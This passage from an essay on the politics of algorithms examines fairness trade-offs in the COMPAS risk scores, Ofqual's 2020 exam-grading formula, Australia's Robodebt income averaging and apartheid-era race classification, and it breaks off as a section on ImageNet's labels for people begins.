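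Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge needs to know what a high score means, and the company argued that it meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's tables largely support this. Of the defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants went on to reoffend. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. Three other critics of ProPublica's analysis, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, found that COMPAS had a related property called calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group.

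Both sides' figures were roughly right. ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended and looked at the scores they had been given, while Northpointe grouped them by score and looked at how many later reoffended. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about ProPublica's analysis, but a judge who has to act on the score will usually care more about Northpointe's.

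Some of the gap reflects differences other than race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the odds of a wrong flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters removed non-reoffenders whom they could not follow for two years but kept reoffenders scored in the same months. This raised the overall reoffending rate to 45 per cent, when it should have been about 36. The mistake affects Northpointe's measure, which depends on how common reoffending is, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates.

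### Why the score could not pass both tests

The two tests conflict because of arithmetic that applies to any prediction, as Chouldechova showed. Call the share of a group who reoffend p, the positive predictive value PPV, and the false negative rate FNR. The score catches a share (1 − FNR) of the reoffenders. For every reoffender it catches, it also wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV other people, since that is what the predictive value means. Multiplying these together gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the number of people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

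False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in how many reoffend. In each group, 60 per cent of the people it flags will reoffend (PPV = 0.6), and it misses 40 per cent of reoffenders (FNR = 0.4).

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
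| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A member of group A who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so the score flags more people there, and the wrong flags are spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Putting the Black reoffending rate into the formula with the white defendants' predictive value and false negative rate gives a false positive rate of 38 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for white defendants. The difference in reoffending therefore accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found.

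Chouldechova sets out three ways to adjust a score. A designer can keep the predictive values equal and also equalise the false positive rates, but the miss rates will then differ. In Broward County, this would have meant missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders. The designer can instead equalise the miss rates and accept unequal false positive rates, as in the table. The third option is to equalise both error rates, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each race, and accept that the share of flagged people who reoffend will differ between groups. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best choice in at least some cases. It would also mean treating two people with the same score differently because of their race, which American courts would be very reluctant to allow.

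Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that does not depend on a cut-off. They considered scores that state a probability, and required that the score be calibrated in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. These conditions generally conflict when the groups reoffend at different rates. Let p be a group's reoffending rate, y the average score of its reoffenders and x the average score of its non-reoffenders. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals p, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect score, where y is 1 and x is 0, so the right-hand side is 0/0 and does not fix p.

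A risk score could come close to meeting all the fairness criteria at once if its predictions were nearly perfect or the groups reoffended at nearly equal rates, but COMPAS's predictions are far from perfect. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it gave the reoffender the higher score about two-thirds of the time.

The result holds for human judges as well as software, so a court cannot avoid the conflict by abandoning the score. It could avoid it only if the groups reoffended at the same rate, and the records cannot show whether they do because they count arrests. In 2015 the American police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. If they are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing. Chouldechova accepts that this could make any test of fairness on such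 data misleading. The problem affects Northpointe's case at least as much as ProPublica's, because a score that means the same chance of arrest for everyone may not mean the same chance of committing a crime.

Choosing the cut-off is another judgement. At ProPublica's cut-off, COMPAS wrongly flagged 1,282 people and missed 1,216, which are roughly equal numbers. Chouldechova cites published estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and 15 times as much as a wrong flag. A county that believed the highest estimate would lower the cut-off and flag many more people who would not have reoffended. The estimates differ so widely partly because they depend on how much harm one thinks it does to jail someone needlessly, and a software company should not decide that.

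### Who chose, and who could have known

Northpointe chose the questions, the formula and the labels. Broward County chose to buy the product, and Wisconsin's corrections department chose a comparison group. There is no sign that any of them deliberately chose between equal predictive values and equal error rates, and they probably did not need to. A formula designed to predict accurately will usually be roughly calibrated for large groups by default, whereas equal error rates take deliberate effort. The people who wrote the formula could therefore make this choice without noticing, much as architects once shut out wheelchair users by drawing ordinary stairs.

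To get the same result, a legislature would have had to pass a law accepting that the courts' scores would wrongly flag law-abiding Black defendants at about twice the rate of law-abiding white ones, and somebody would have objected. Connolly (2024), in *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis*, makes this point about computing in general, using Winner's bridges and Paltieli's remark that they were political but "also eliminated politics". The history of the bridges is less certain than Connolly allows, but the point applies well to COMPAS.

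Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, tried to find out how his score worked. A judge had sentenced him to six years in prison for trying to flee the police. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and he said he had driven it only afterwards. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the judge cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk to the community. His lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued on appeal that the secret formula made it impossible to challenge the score's scientific validity, and that it was wrong to take Loomis's sex into account.

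The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled 7–0 against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices noted that he could check his own answers and the public records behind the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But they barred judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required the report to carry warnings. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, these include warnings that the method is secret and that nobody had tested it on Wisconsin's population. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* adds that the justices cited ProPublica's analysis as a cause for concern about race. The vendor, equivant, welcomed the ruling, and its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents it as permission to carry on.

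Even if Loomis had won access to the formula, he could not have learned its error rates from it. A formula shows how much weight a missed school year or an earlier arrest carries. To find the false positive rate for Black defendants, someone has to score thousands of people, wait two years and sort the results by race. ProPublica could calculate that rate because of Florida's records law. Dwork and Minow write that criminal defendants have few if any ways to question such algorithms, and no part in building them.

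Officials were in a much better position. A corrections department already has the few numbers needed for the false positive rate formula, so it could have worked out before buying any score that some errors would be unequal. It could also have read the research. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army published a study of 532 men on a work-release programme, using a rival score that had wrongly rated 42.7 per cent of the Black men as high risk, against 27.7 per cent of the white men. Whiteacre urged prisons and jails to run the same simple check on their own scores. ProPublica later followed his method, but few others seem to have done so. When Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American scoring methods in 2013, they found that most had been tested for accuracy only once or twice, often by their own developers, and Desmarais could find no substantial body of research on racial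 bias.

Criminal risk scores support Winner's idea of advance scrutiny better than the bridges or the tomato harvester do. The unequal errors were foreseeable from arithmetic and a published study, and citizens could have debated them without knowing any trade secrets.

### When judges overrule the score

All this would matter much less if judges ignored the scores. Many do, but the best evidence, from Virginia, shows that the scores still affect sentences. In the early 2000s the state added a score to its sentencing guidelines, hoping to keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of prison. The guidelines recommended an alternative such as probation for anyone below a cut-off, but the judge made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, compared otherwise similar people who scored just above and just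 below the cut-off. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

So the score had some influence, but judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative to prison. The total number of non-violent offenders behind bars did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, judges seemed to use the score less. Earlier researchers had hoped for much more, and one simulation of bail decisions suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without jailing more people. A more sophisticated program would probably not have made the Virginia scheme work. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to their study describes one that Stevenson and Doleac built using more information about each offender. It ranked a random pair of people correctly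 59 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the state's score.

Much of the disagreement between judges and the score was about age. Young people reoffend more, so almost every risk score counts youth heavily against a defendant. Judges have traditionally counted it in the defendant's favour, because they think the young are less to blame. Full compliance with the recommendations would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual increase was 4 points. The published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), concludes that full compliance would have meant fewer people in prison overall but longer sentences for the young. Whoever wrote age into the formula took a position on how much youth excuses, which the judges did not accept.

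Statewide, the score had no detectable effect on racial gaps in sentencing, but the gaps grew in the courts that relied on it most. Black defendants tended to have higher scores, and judges were also more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. In the appendix, the difference in sentence length is roughly 12 per cent, after allowing for the score, the recommended sentence and the judge.

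Results elsewhere have been mixed. An opinion article in The Hill compares three places that adopted pretrial risk scores. In New Jersey, the score contributed to a steep fall in the number of people in jail awaiting trial. In Lucas County, Ohio, the detention rate rose. Kentucky made the scores compulsory by law, and detention fell a little, then drifted back up as judges returned to their old habits.

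The same score can therefore have quite different results in different courts, which a study of the software alone would miss. This fits Winner's view, since he counted the people who run a technical system as part of it. But the design still matters. Virginia's cut-off changed sentences even when judges were free to ignore it, and which errors matter most depends on how judges use the scores they do accept.

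The sociologist Sino Esthappan looked at this last question in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), interviewing 27 judges in four large city courts between July 2022 and July 2023. Pretrial hearings often last about five minutes, and the judges worked under pressure from heavy caseloads, the law and public opinion. They brought up scores selectively, to justify harsher decisions. If that is common, ProPublica's measure becomes more important, because a judge who cites high scores and ignores low ones exposes wrongly flagged defendants to the full harm of the error and gives low-scoring defendants little of the benefit.

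Scores may sometimes help defendants by giving judges political cover. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet sentences for these offenders fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges could use a low score to justify leniency. Several judges had told them that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge far more than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

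At the turn of the century, only twelve American jurisdictions used risk scores for pretrial decisions. By 2022, Esthappan reports, eleven states used them statewide, as did 228 counties in other states. Stevenson and Doleac's 2023 appendix lists 27 states with some form of risk score at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits them, though some entries rest on sources from about a decade earlier. Regulation has not kept pace. *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, noted that criminal justice, unlike other areas of law, has no detailed regulations on what a risk assessment should contain, who should review it or how courts should check it. It also found that judges were divided about the scores and very uneven in using them.

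Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from that person's profile or personality traits. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime, so a score that a judge reads alongside a convicted person's record would probably still be legal.

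## Grades and welfare debts worked out from averages

Judges can ignore a criminal risk score, as many in Virginia did. Pupils in England in 2020 and welfare claimants in Australia from 2015 had less protection, because a formula's output usually became a grade or a debt without anyone reconsidering the case. Both formulas treated an average as a fact about one person. The English formula relied mainly on the past results of a pupil's school, and the Australian one on a person's income over a whole year. Ofqual, the English exam regulator, dropped its formula within four days of the results, while the Australian government kept using its own for more than four years.

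### How England graded pupils without exams

English pupils take A levels at about 18, and universities choose students largely by their grades, which run from A* to E, with U for a fail. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. He then told Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years", which constrained the formula before anyone had written it.

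According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the regulator asked schools and colleges for the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject, and for the pupil's rank among everyone at the school taking that subject. Earlier research suggested that teachers are too optimistic about roughly a third of their pupils and too pessimistic about a sixth, but are good at ranking them.

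Teachers' grades in 2020 were also optimistic, and would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent and the share of grades at B or above from 51 to 65 per cent. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how each pupil would do on a good day. That is reasonable for one pupil, but some pupils have a bad day every year, so across the country it produces too many high grades.

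Ofqual therefore kept the rankings and, for most classes, set the teachers' grades aside. For each subject at each school, the method went like this:

1. Find the share of the school's pupils who got each grade or higher in the subject over the past three years. Call this c.
2. Sort pupils nationally into ten bands by their average result at GCSE, the exams they take at 16, and find how pupils in each band usually do in the subject.
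3. Use those national figures to predict the results of the school's past pupils (p) and of this year's pupils (q).
4. Adjust the school's record by the difference, to get this year's predicted share, P = c + r(q − p). Here r is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could trace, among past or present pupils, whichever is lower.
5. Lay the teachers' ranking over these shares, so that the top pupils get the highest grades until those run out, and so on down the list.
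6. Give each pupil a notional mark based on their position within the grade, then move the grade boundaries nationally until the subject's results match the national prediction.

If a school's pupils usually do better than their GCSE results would suggest, the school keeps that advantage, because only the change between p and q counts. In Ofqual's own example, 42.7 per cent of a school's past pupils got a B or higher. This year's class had better GCSE results, which raised the figure to 47.5 per cent, and 17 of the 35 pupils got a B or higher.

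None of these steps uses the teacher's grade for a pupil. The pupil's own GCSE results count only as part of the class's results in step 4.

Ofqual made an exception for small classes, because a few past results don't predict the next ones well. It took the harmonic mean of this year's class size and the total number of pupils in the past three years, which stays fairly low if either number is low. If the result was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the formula decided, and in between Ofqual blended the two. For a class that had stayed the same size for years, the harmonic mean is one and a half times that size, so a class of three kept its teachers' grades and a class of more than ten got the formula's.

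### A strong pupil at a weak school

Suppose Amina is the best of 20 pupils taking a subject at a college where 60 pupils took it in the past three years and none got above a B. Her teacher expects her to get an A, and her GCSE results put her in the second-highest band. The class is like earlier classes, except that Amina has taken the place of a pupil from the sixth band. Ofqual can trace everyone's GCSE results, so r is 1.

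In the national figures that Ofqual uses for its example, 44.8 per cent of pupils in the second band got an A or higher, compared with 3.8 per cent in the sixth. Swapping one pupil in 20 adds (44.8 − 3.8)/20, or about 2 percentage points, to the college's predicted share of As. The same calculation for the other grades gives this:

| Grade or higher | A* | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
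| College's past results | 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 75% | 95% |
| Adjustment for GCSE results (points) | +0.5 | +2.1 | +3.1 | +2.4 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Predicted pupils out of 20 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 2.61 | 8.48 | 15.21 | 19.04 |
| Pupils who get it | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 19 |

The calculation allots the college four-tenths of an A. Ofqual's rounding gives the top pupil an A only if the school is allotted at least half of one, so Amina gets a B. Her notional mark puts her 96 per cent of the way up the B band, so a small national change in the grade boundary could still raise her to an A. The lowest-ranked pupil fails, whatever the teacher expected, because one in 20 of the college's earlier pupils failed.

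If Amina had been in the top GCSE band, the college would have been due 0.75 of an A and she would have got an A. She still could not have got an A*, although 36 per cent of pupils in that band nationally did. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a paper named after a chant at the pupils' protests, states that the model could not predict an A* at a school that had never had one. That is a little too strong, because if the class had had two such pupils, the better one would have got an A*. But Stinson is right about the main fault, which is that Amina's grade depended on who else was in her class and who had been there before her.

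Ofqual had also considered a formula that gave teachers' grades some weight in every class, but less in bigger ones. If Amina's teacher had given only her an A, that formula would have entitled the college to 0.51 of an A, enough for her to get one. Ofqual rejected the formula because teachers' grades would have kept a noticeable influence even in fairly large classes, where it wanted the statistics to decide.

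### What Ofqual tested

Ofqual considered three broad ways of correcting the teachers' grades. It could have lowered every school's grades by the same amount, but pupils at schools with generous teachers would then have kept much of their advantage over pupils at cautious ones. It could have predicted each pupil's grade from their own GCSE results. That would have helped some pupils like Amina, but GCSE results are only a moderate guide to one person's A-level results, and Ofqual thought that overriding teachers' rankings in this way might be "akin to profiling". It chose a middle course and predicted results for each school.

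Ofqual listed 11 models of this kind. It tested them mainly by how often each would have predicted a pupil's exact 2019 grade. Eight used regression, a standard statistical technique for fitting a relationship to data. The other three started directly from the school's past results and predicted at least as well as nearly all the regression models. They were also easier to explain, and easier for the exam boards to run in up to 157 qualifications at once.

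All 11 models first calculated a set of grades for the school and then assigned them to students by rank. Choosing a different model might have changed the number of As at Amina's college, but her own work still would not have decided her grade. Ofqual made the important choice before the models were tested, when it decided that the statistics should outweigh the teachers' grades.

In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the chosen model predicted more than 90 per cent of grades to within one grade. But that figure leaves out schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject. Ofqual also tested the model using the true order of pupils from their 2019 exam marks. Teachers in 2020 could not know their pupils' true order, so the real accuracy must have been lower. Even an error of one grade often decides whether a pupil gets a university place.

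In biology, the model was less accurate at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual replied that the model's errors did not systematically favour anyone. That may be true of schools as a whole, but the model tends to give strong pupils at weak schools lower grades than they deserve, and weak pupils at strong schools higher ones. These errors cancel out in a national average. Ofqual's main check for unfairness before results came out compared schools with different proportions of poor or minority pupils, so it could not have detected errors affecting pupils who were unlike the rest of their school.

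### The results and the reversal

Ofqual released A-level results and the full description of its method on 13 August 2020. The formula had lowered 39.1 per cent of the 718,276 grades teachers submitted: 35.6 per cent by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three or more. It had raised 2.2 per cent. About 25,000 results dropped by two or more grades.

Every type of school did better than in 2019, but some improved much more than others. At fee-charging independent schools, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, to 48.6 per cent. It rose by 2 points at state comprehensives, and by only 0.3 points, to 20.8 per cent, at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual said that the increases varied as they would in an ordinary year. That is hard to accept, because according to Ofqual's own figures the share had fallen by between 1.1 and 1.9 points at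 all five main types of school a year earlier.

Stinson writes that private-school pupils got higher grades on average and pupils at state schools in poor neighbourhoods got lower ones. Very few pupils anywhere got higher grades than their teachers had given them. State schools as a group did no worse than the previous year, but the gains were unfair because they were shared so unequally.

The exception for small classes is the most likely reason. The biggest gains were in subjects that schools tend to teach in small groups. In Latin, the share of pupils with an A or higher was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction, while in maths it was 0.4 points above. Classes of five are more common at fee-charging schools than at large colleges, though Ofqual's report does not separate the effects of class size and school type. Ofqual had expected small classes to do well. It refused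 to mark larger classes down to keep the national total steady, so that no one in a large class would be worse off in absolute terms. But pupils compete for university places, and Ofqual itself described grades as a form of currency when it argued against letting them all rise.

Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of government emails, includes a message, apparently from before results day, whose writer warned that pupils would be judged on their schools' record, "not on individual merit". The writer added that the method would hold back improving schools, and asked how the government would protect poor pupils and those from ethnic minorities.

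Ofqual had also consulted the public that spring. Of those who responded, 54 per cent agreed that it should put more weight on statistical expectations than on teachers' grades, and 45 per cent agreed that it should ignore whether a school was improving. Its reason for ignoring improvement was that only 0.8 per cent of schools had beaten the national trend at GCSE in both 2015 and 2016. The consultation gave people a chance to examine the system in advance, which is more than Winner's citizens usually get. But they were responding to a principle, because the full method came out on the same day as the grades. An example like Amina's would have told them far more about what they were agreeing to.

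Pupils protested in the streets, and on 17 August Ofqual gave way. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that each pupil then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. This solved Amina's problem but brought back the one Ofqual had been trying to prevent, since pupils with generous teachers now did better than pupils with strict ones. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that average grades rose most at schools with weaker past results, mainly because schools where most pupils already get top grades have little room to improve.

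### Income spread over a year

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Australia calculates benefits by the fortnight, and a person who earns more in a fortnight receives less, but the tax office gave the welfare department annual income figures. The department's software divided each person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

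Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims benefit from January to June, truthfully declaring no income while she is claiming. The software averages her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. For simplicity, suppose also that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The software would then calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

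Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people who claim benefit for part of a year usually claim because their earnings have dropped, so their average for the year is higher than what they earned while claiming. The errors therefore tended to go against the claimant. The department was also looking for debts, so it had little reason to notice errors in the claimant's favour.

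The Robodebt scheme began in 2015 to save money in the federal budget. It covered benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

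### Who had to prove the debt

A government that demands money back would normally have to show that the person owes it. Here that meant showing what she earned each fortnight, which it could do from her payslips or her employer's payroll records but not from a yearly total from the tax office.

Robodebt reversed this in practice. When the software found a mismatch, the department wrote to the person and asked her to explain it. If she sent payslips that settled the matter, the debt could shrink or disappear. If she did not reply, or no longer had the payslips, the department used the average instead and sent her a bill. A lawyer quoted in LSJ, an Australian law journal, said that the system "effectively shifted the onus" of proving whether a debt existed onto welfare recipients.

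Parliament had not voted for this change. The income rules in the Social Security Act were still the same, and someone reading them would have believed that she owed only what she had been overpaid. The change was in the program's default, the value it used when it had no better information. This default determined whether a person with no savings and a five-year-old gap in her paperwork owed the state thousands of dollars, though an engineer might see it as a routine way to handle missing data.

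People with the fewest resources had the most trouble getting the evidence. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that some recipients could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Staff were supposed to exclude vulnerable people or give them more help, but they applied the vulnerability markers inconsistently, and these often expired. The department passed some debts to private collectors, who had an incentive to remind people of the government's enforcement powers.

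Some claimants challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Its first tier repeatedly rejected the use of averaging, but the scheme continued. A decision about one person's debt did not oblige the department to reconsider anyone else's, and most of the others would never have heard of it. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

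It probably matters that the English pupils all received their grades on the same morning. They could compare results with their classmates within minutes, and their parents and teachers knew what grades they had expected. A Robodebt letter came to one person at home and was about wages from years before. The recipient could easily think she had made a mistake on a form.

### The Royal Commission and the compensation

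In 2020 the government settled a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a large group of people, and cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Scott Morrison, the prime minister, apologised. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, describes these events. The next government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to collect evidence, under the former judge Catherine Holmes, who reported on 7 July 2023.

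Holmes found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Act's rules for calculating income. In her report, quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), she called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and wrote that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". She also criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner, two of the bodies that might have been expected to stop it.

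The preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, suggests that Holmes had expected mainly to find out how such a "patently unreliable methodology" got into a government scheme. She was startled by how many other failures she found. Officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, had rushed it into use and had given little thought to the people it would affect. These findings undermine any defence that blames the software. The arithmetic was simple enough for anyone in the department to check by hand, and the rule it broke was already in the law.

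JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) lists some of the recommendations. Holmes wanted a six-year limit on recovering debts, which would spare people from having to find very old payslips. She also proposed a legal framework for automated decisions in government services and a body to monitor and audit them. Such a body would come close to the permanent scrutiny of technical systems that Winner wanted, although it would check systems that officials had already decided to build.

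SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported on 23 June that a court had approved a further settlement, and that Robodebt had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion after several class actions. That is well above the total debt the scheme had raised. About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

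Parliament then had to exempt the payments from its own income rules, because a lump sum for wrongly assessed income might otherwise have affected someone's benefits. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the exempting bill entered the House of Representatives on 10 September and had passed by 18 September. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reported in late August that the company financing the lawsuit was appealing over its own share.

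### Whether average accuracy is political

Stinson, who teaches philosophy and computing at Queen's University in Canada, wrote the paper in 2022 and posted it online in 2025. Stinson disputes the claim that algorithms are just mathematics and that any bias must come from the data or the people involved. Stinson sees an algorithm as a set of rules for a particular task, and rules that are harmless for one task can be unfair for another.

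In 2020, for example, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically by surname, but were slow to hire enough teachers. Children with surnames beginning with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. No one had collected bad data, and sorting by surname would have done no harm if there had been enough teachers.

Stinson then turns to a rule that is much more common in machine learning, where software learns patterns from examples. Designers often choose the model with the highest average accuracy. If 90 per cent of the people in the data belong to one group, a change that makes the model one point more accurate for them and eight points less accurate for everyone else still raises the average. For example, makers calibrated some blood-oxygen monitors for lighter skin, and those devices often miss dangerously low oxygen levels in people with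 dark skin. Stinson concludes that maximising average accuracy is "strongly compatible with prioritizing the needs of the majority", and is therefore inherently political in Winner's sense. Stinson adds in a footnote that this is not a claim that nearly all machine learning works this way.

The paper supports this with k-means, a basic method for sorting data into groups around a chosen number of centres. Placing two clinics along a road is much like choosing those centres. Suppose 50 households live at kilometre 0, 50 at kilometre 10 and two at kilometre 30. Putting the clinics at 0 and 10 minimises total travel, at 40 kilometres, but leaves the last two households 20 kilometres from the nearest clinic. Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala, whose work Stinson cites, changed the goal of k-means so that a small, distant group gets its own centre. On this road, that would mean clinics at kilometres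 5 and 30. The two distant households would not have to travel, but the other hundred would each travel five kilometres, raising the total to 500.

The road example shows that Stinson is right that the goal is a choice with winners and losers, and that an engineer can make it without noticing. The example doesn't show that the average is always the wrong choice, since many fair-minded people would leave the clinics at 0 and 10. The conflict also depends on having only two clinics. With a third at kilometre 30, everyone could be next to one. Similarly, if a model has enough information and flexibility to treat groups differently, improving its accuracy for a minority also improves the average.

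The classification is less convincing. A designer who dislikes the effects of average accuracy can choose another goal and keep the rest of the system, as Ghadiri and colleagues did, which fits Winner's description of flexible technologies. Stinson could answer that the claim is about the goal itself, which favours the majority for as long as anyone uses it. But a nine-foot bridge also keeps out tall buses for as long as it stands, and Winner still counted the parkway bridges as flexible because someone could have built them higher. If every fixed feature were inherently political, his distinction between flexible and inherently political technologies would be useless. It would also lead people to ban systems that they could fix with a redesign.

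Ofqual's formula fits Stinson's account in part. Ofqual chose its model largely by how often it predicted the right grade, and that kind of test favours pupils who are typical of their school. But the advantage for independent schools probably came from the exception Ofqual made for small classes because it did not trust the statistics for them. Stinson suggests that the designers failed to imagine a talented pupil at a struggling school. Ofqual's report suggests instead that they accepted the risk, since it states that some pupils would inevitably get lower grades than they would have earned.

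The accuracy test had a simpler fault, because it treated grades that were too low and grades that were too high as equally bad. Ofqual had already written that under-grading many pupils would have "far more significant consequences", since a low grade could stop a pupil from moving on to the next stage of education. A test that reflected this would have weighted the two errors differently, just as a court has to decide how much worse it is to jail someone needlessly than to release someone who reoffends. When Ofqual let every pupil keep the higher of two grades, it stopped counting over-grading as an error at all.

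Stinson's argument does not explain Robodebt, because the department was not trying to maximise accuracy. Nor did averaging sacrifice an unusual few for the sake of the majority. It worked for people with steady earnings all year, but they are much less likely to claim benefit for half the year, so the method suited the general workforce better than the people the department used it on. A better statistical estimate would have produced fewer wrong bills, but the Act required each person's actual earnings in each fortnight, which no estimate could establish.

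## The labels image-recognition systems give to people

Australia's welfare department could have found out what each claimant really earned, but better evidence cannot fix some systems that sort people, because their list of possible answers leaves out the correct one. A classifier is software that assigns each person or item to one of a fixed set of categories, so whoever writes the list of categories decides whom the software can recognise.

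### Race classification under apartheid

Governments sorted people in this way long before they had computers. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) examined several such systems, from doctors' disease categories to South African race law. They argue that people often present political choices of categories as purely technical, and that these choices become harder to see as everyday work comes to depend on them. Winner made much the same argument about machines and roads.

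South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 divided everyone into four groups: Europeans, Asiatics, "Coloured" people (the official term for people of mixed descent) and "natives", whom officials also called Bantu. A person's group determined where they could live and work, and which ambulance could pick them up. Officials made the first assignments from the categories on the 1951 census returns and gave each person an identity number. The director of the census could later change an entry after giving the person notice and a hearing.

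Officials sorted people by two methods at once. The law treated race as strictly definable, while police, tram drivers and judges went by people's appearance and the company they kept. At a meeting in Johannesburg in 1952, a doctor named M. Shapiro remarked drily that a policeman or tram conductor could assign a race with more conviction than a geneticist could. Geneticists were less sure because the groups had no scientific basis, so no better test could have shown which one a person "really" belonged to.

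Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician from Cape Town, had a Coloured father and a white mother, and officials first classified him as white. Under apartheid they reclassified him as Coloured, then changed his classification twice more as he married women of different groups and moved house. Finally they classified both him and his Asian wife, Farina, as Coloured, which allowed the family to live together. He was fifty by then and, by Bowker and Star's count, had crossed racial lines five times.

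Two laws could also put the same person in different groups. The child of an Indian father and an African mother would probably grow up in the father's area. At 16 the child would receive an identity card, usually naming the less privileged parent's group, and might then have to leave home. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the way a classification can twist a life that does not fit it.

The confusion occasionally helped someone. A trader known as Mr T., whose sons had served in the army as Europeans, asked an official to classify him as African so that he could keep his business in an African area, and the official agreed. But he could ask only for one of the four groups on the list, and even a scrupulous official with plenty of time for each case would have had to put every South African in one of them.

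### How ImageNet got its categories for people

Although police do not enforce the labels in an image collection, the researchers who built the most influential collection also adopted a list of categories that was not designed for labeling images, and had people apply it by eye.

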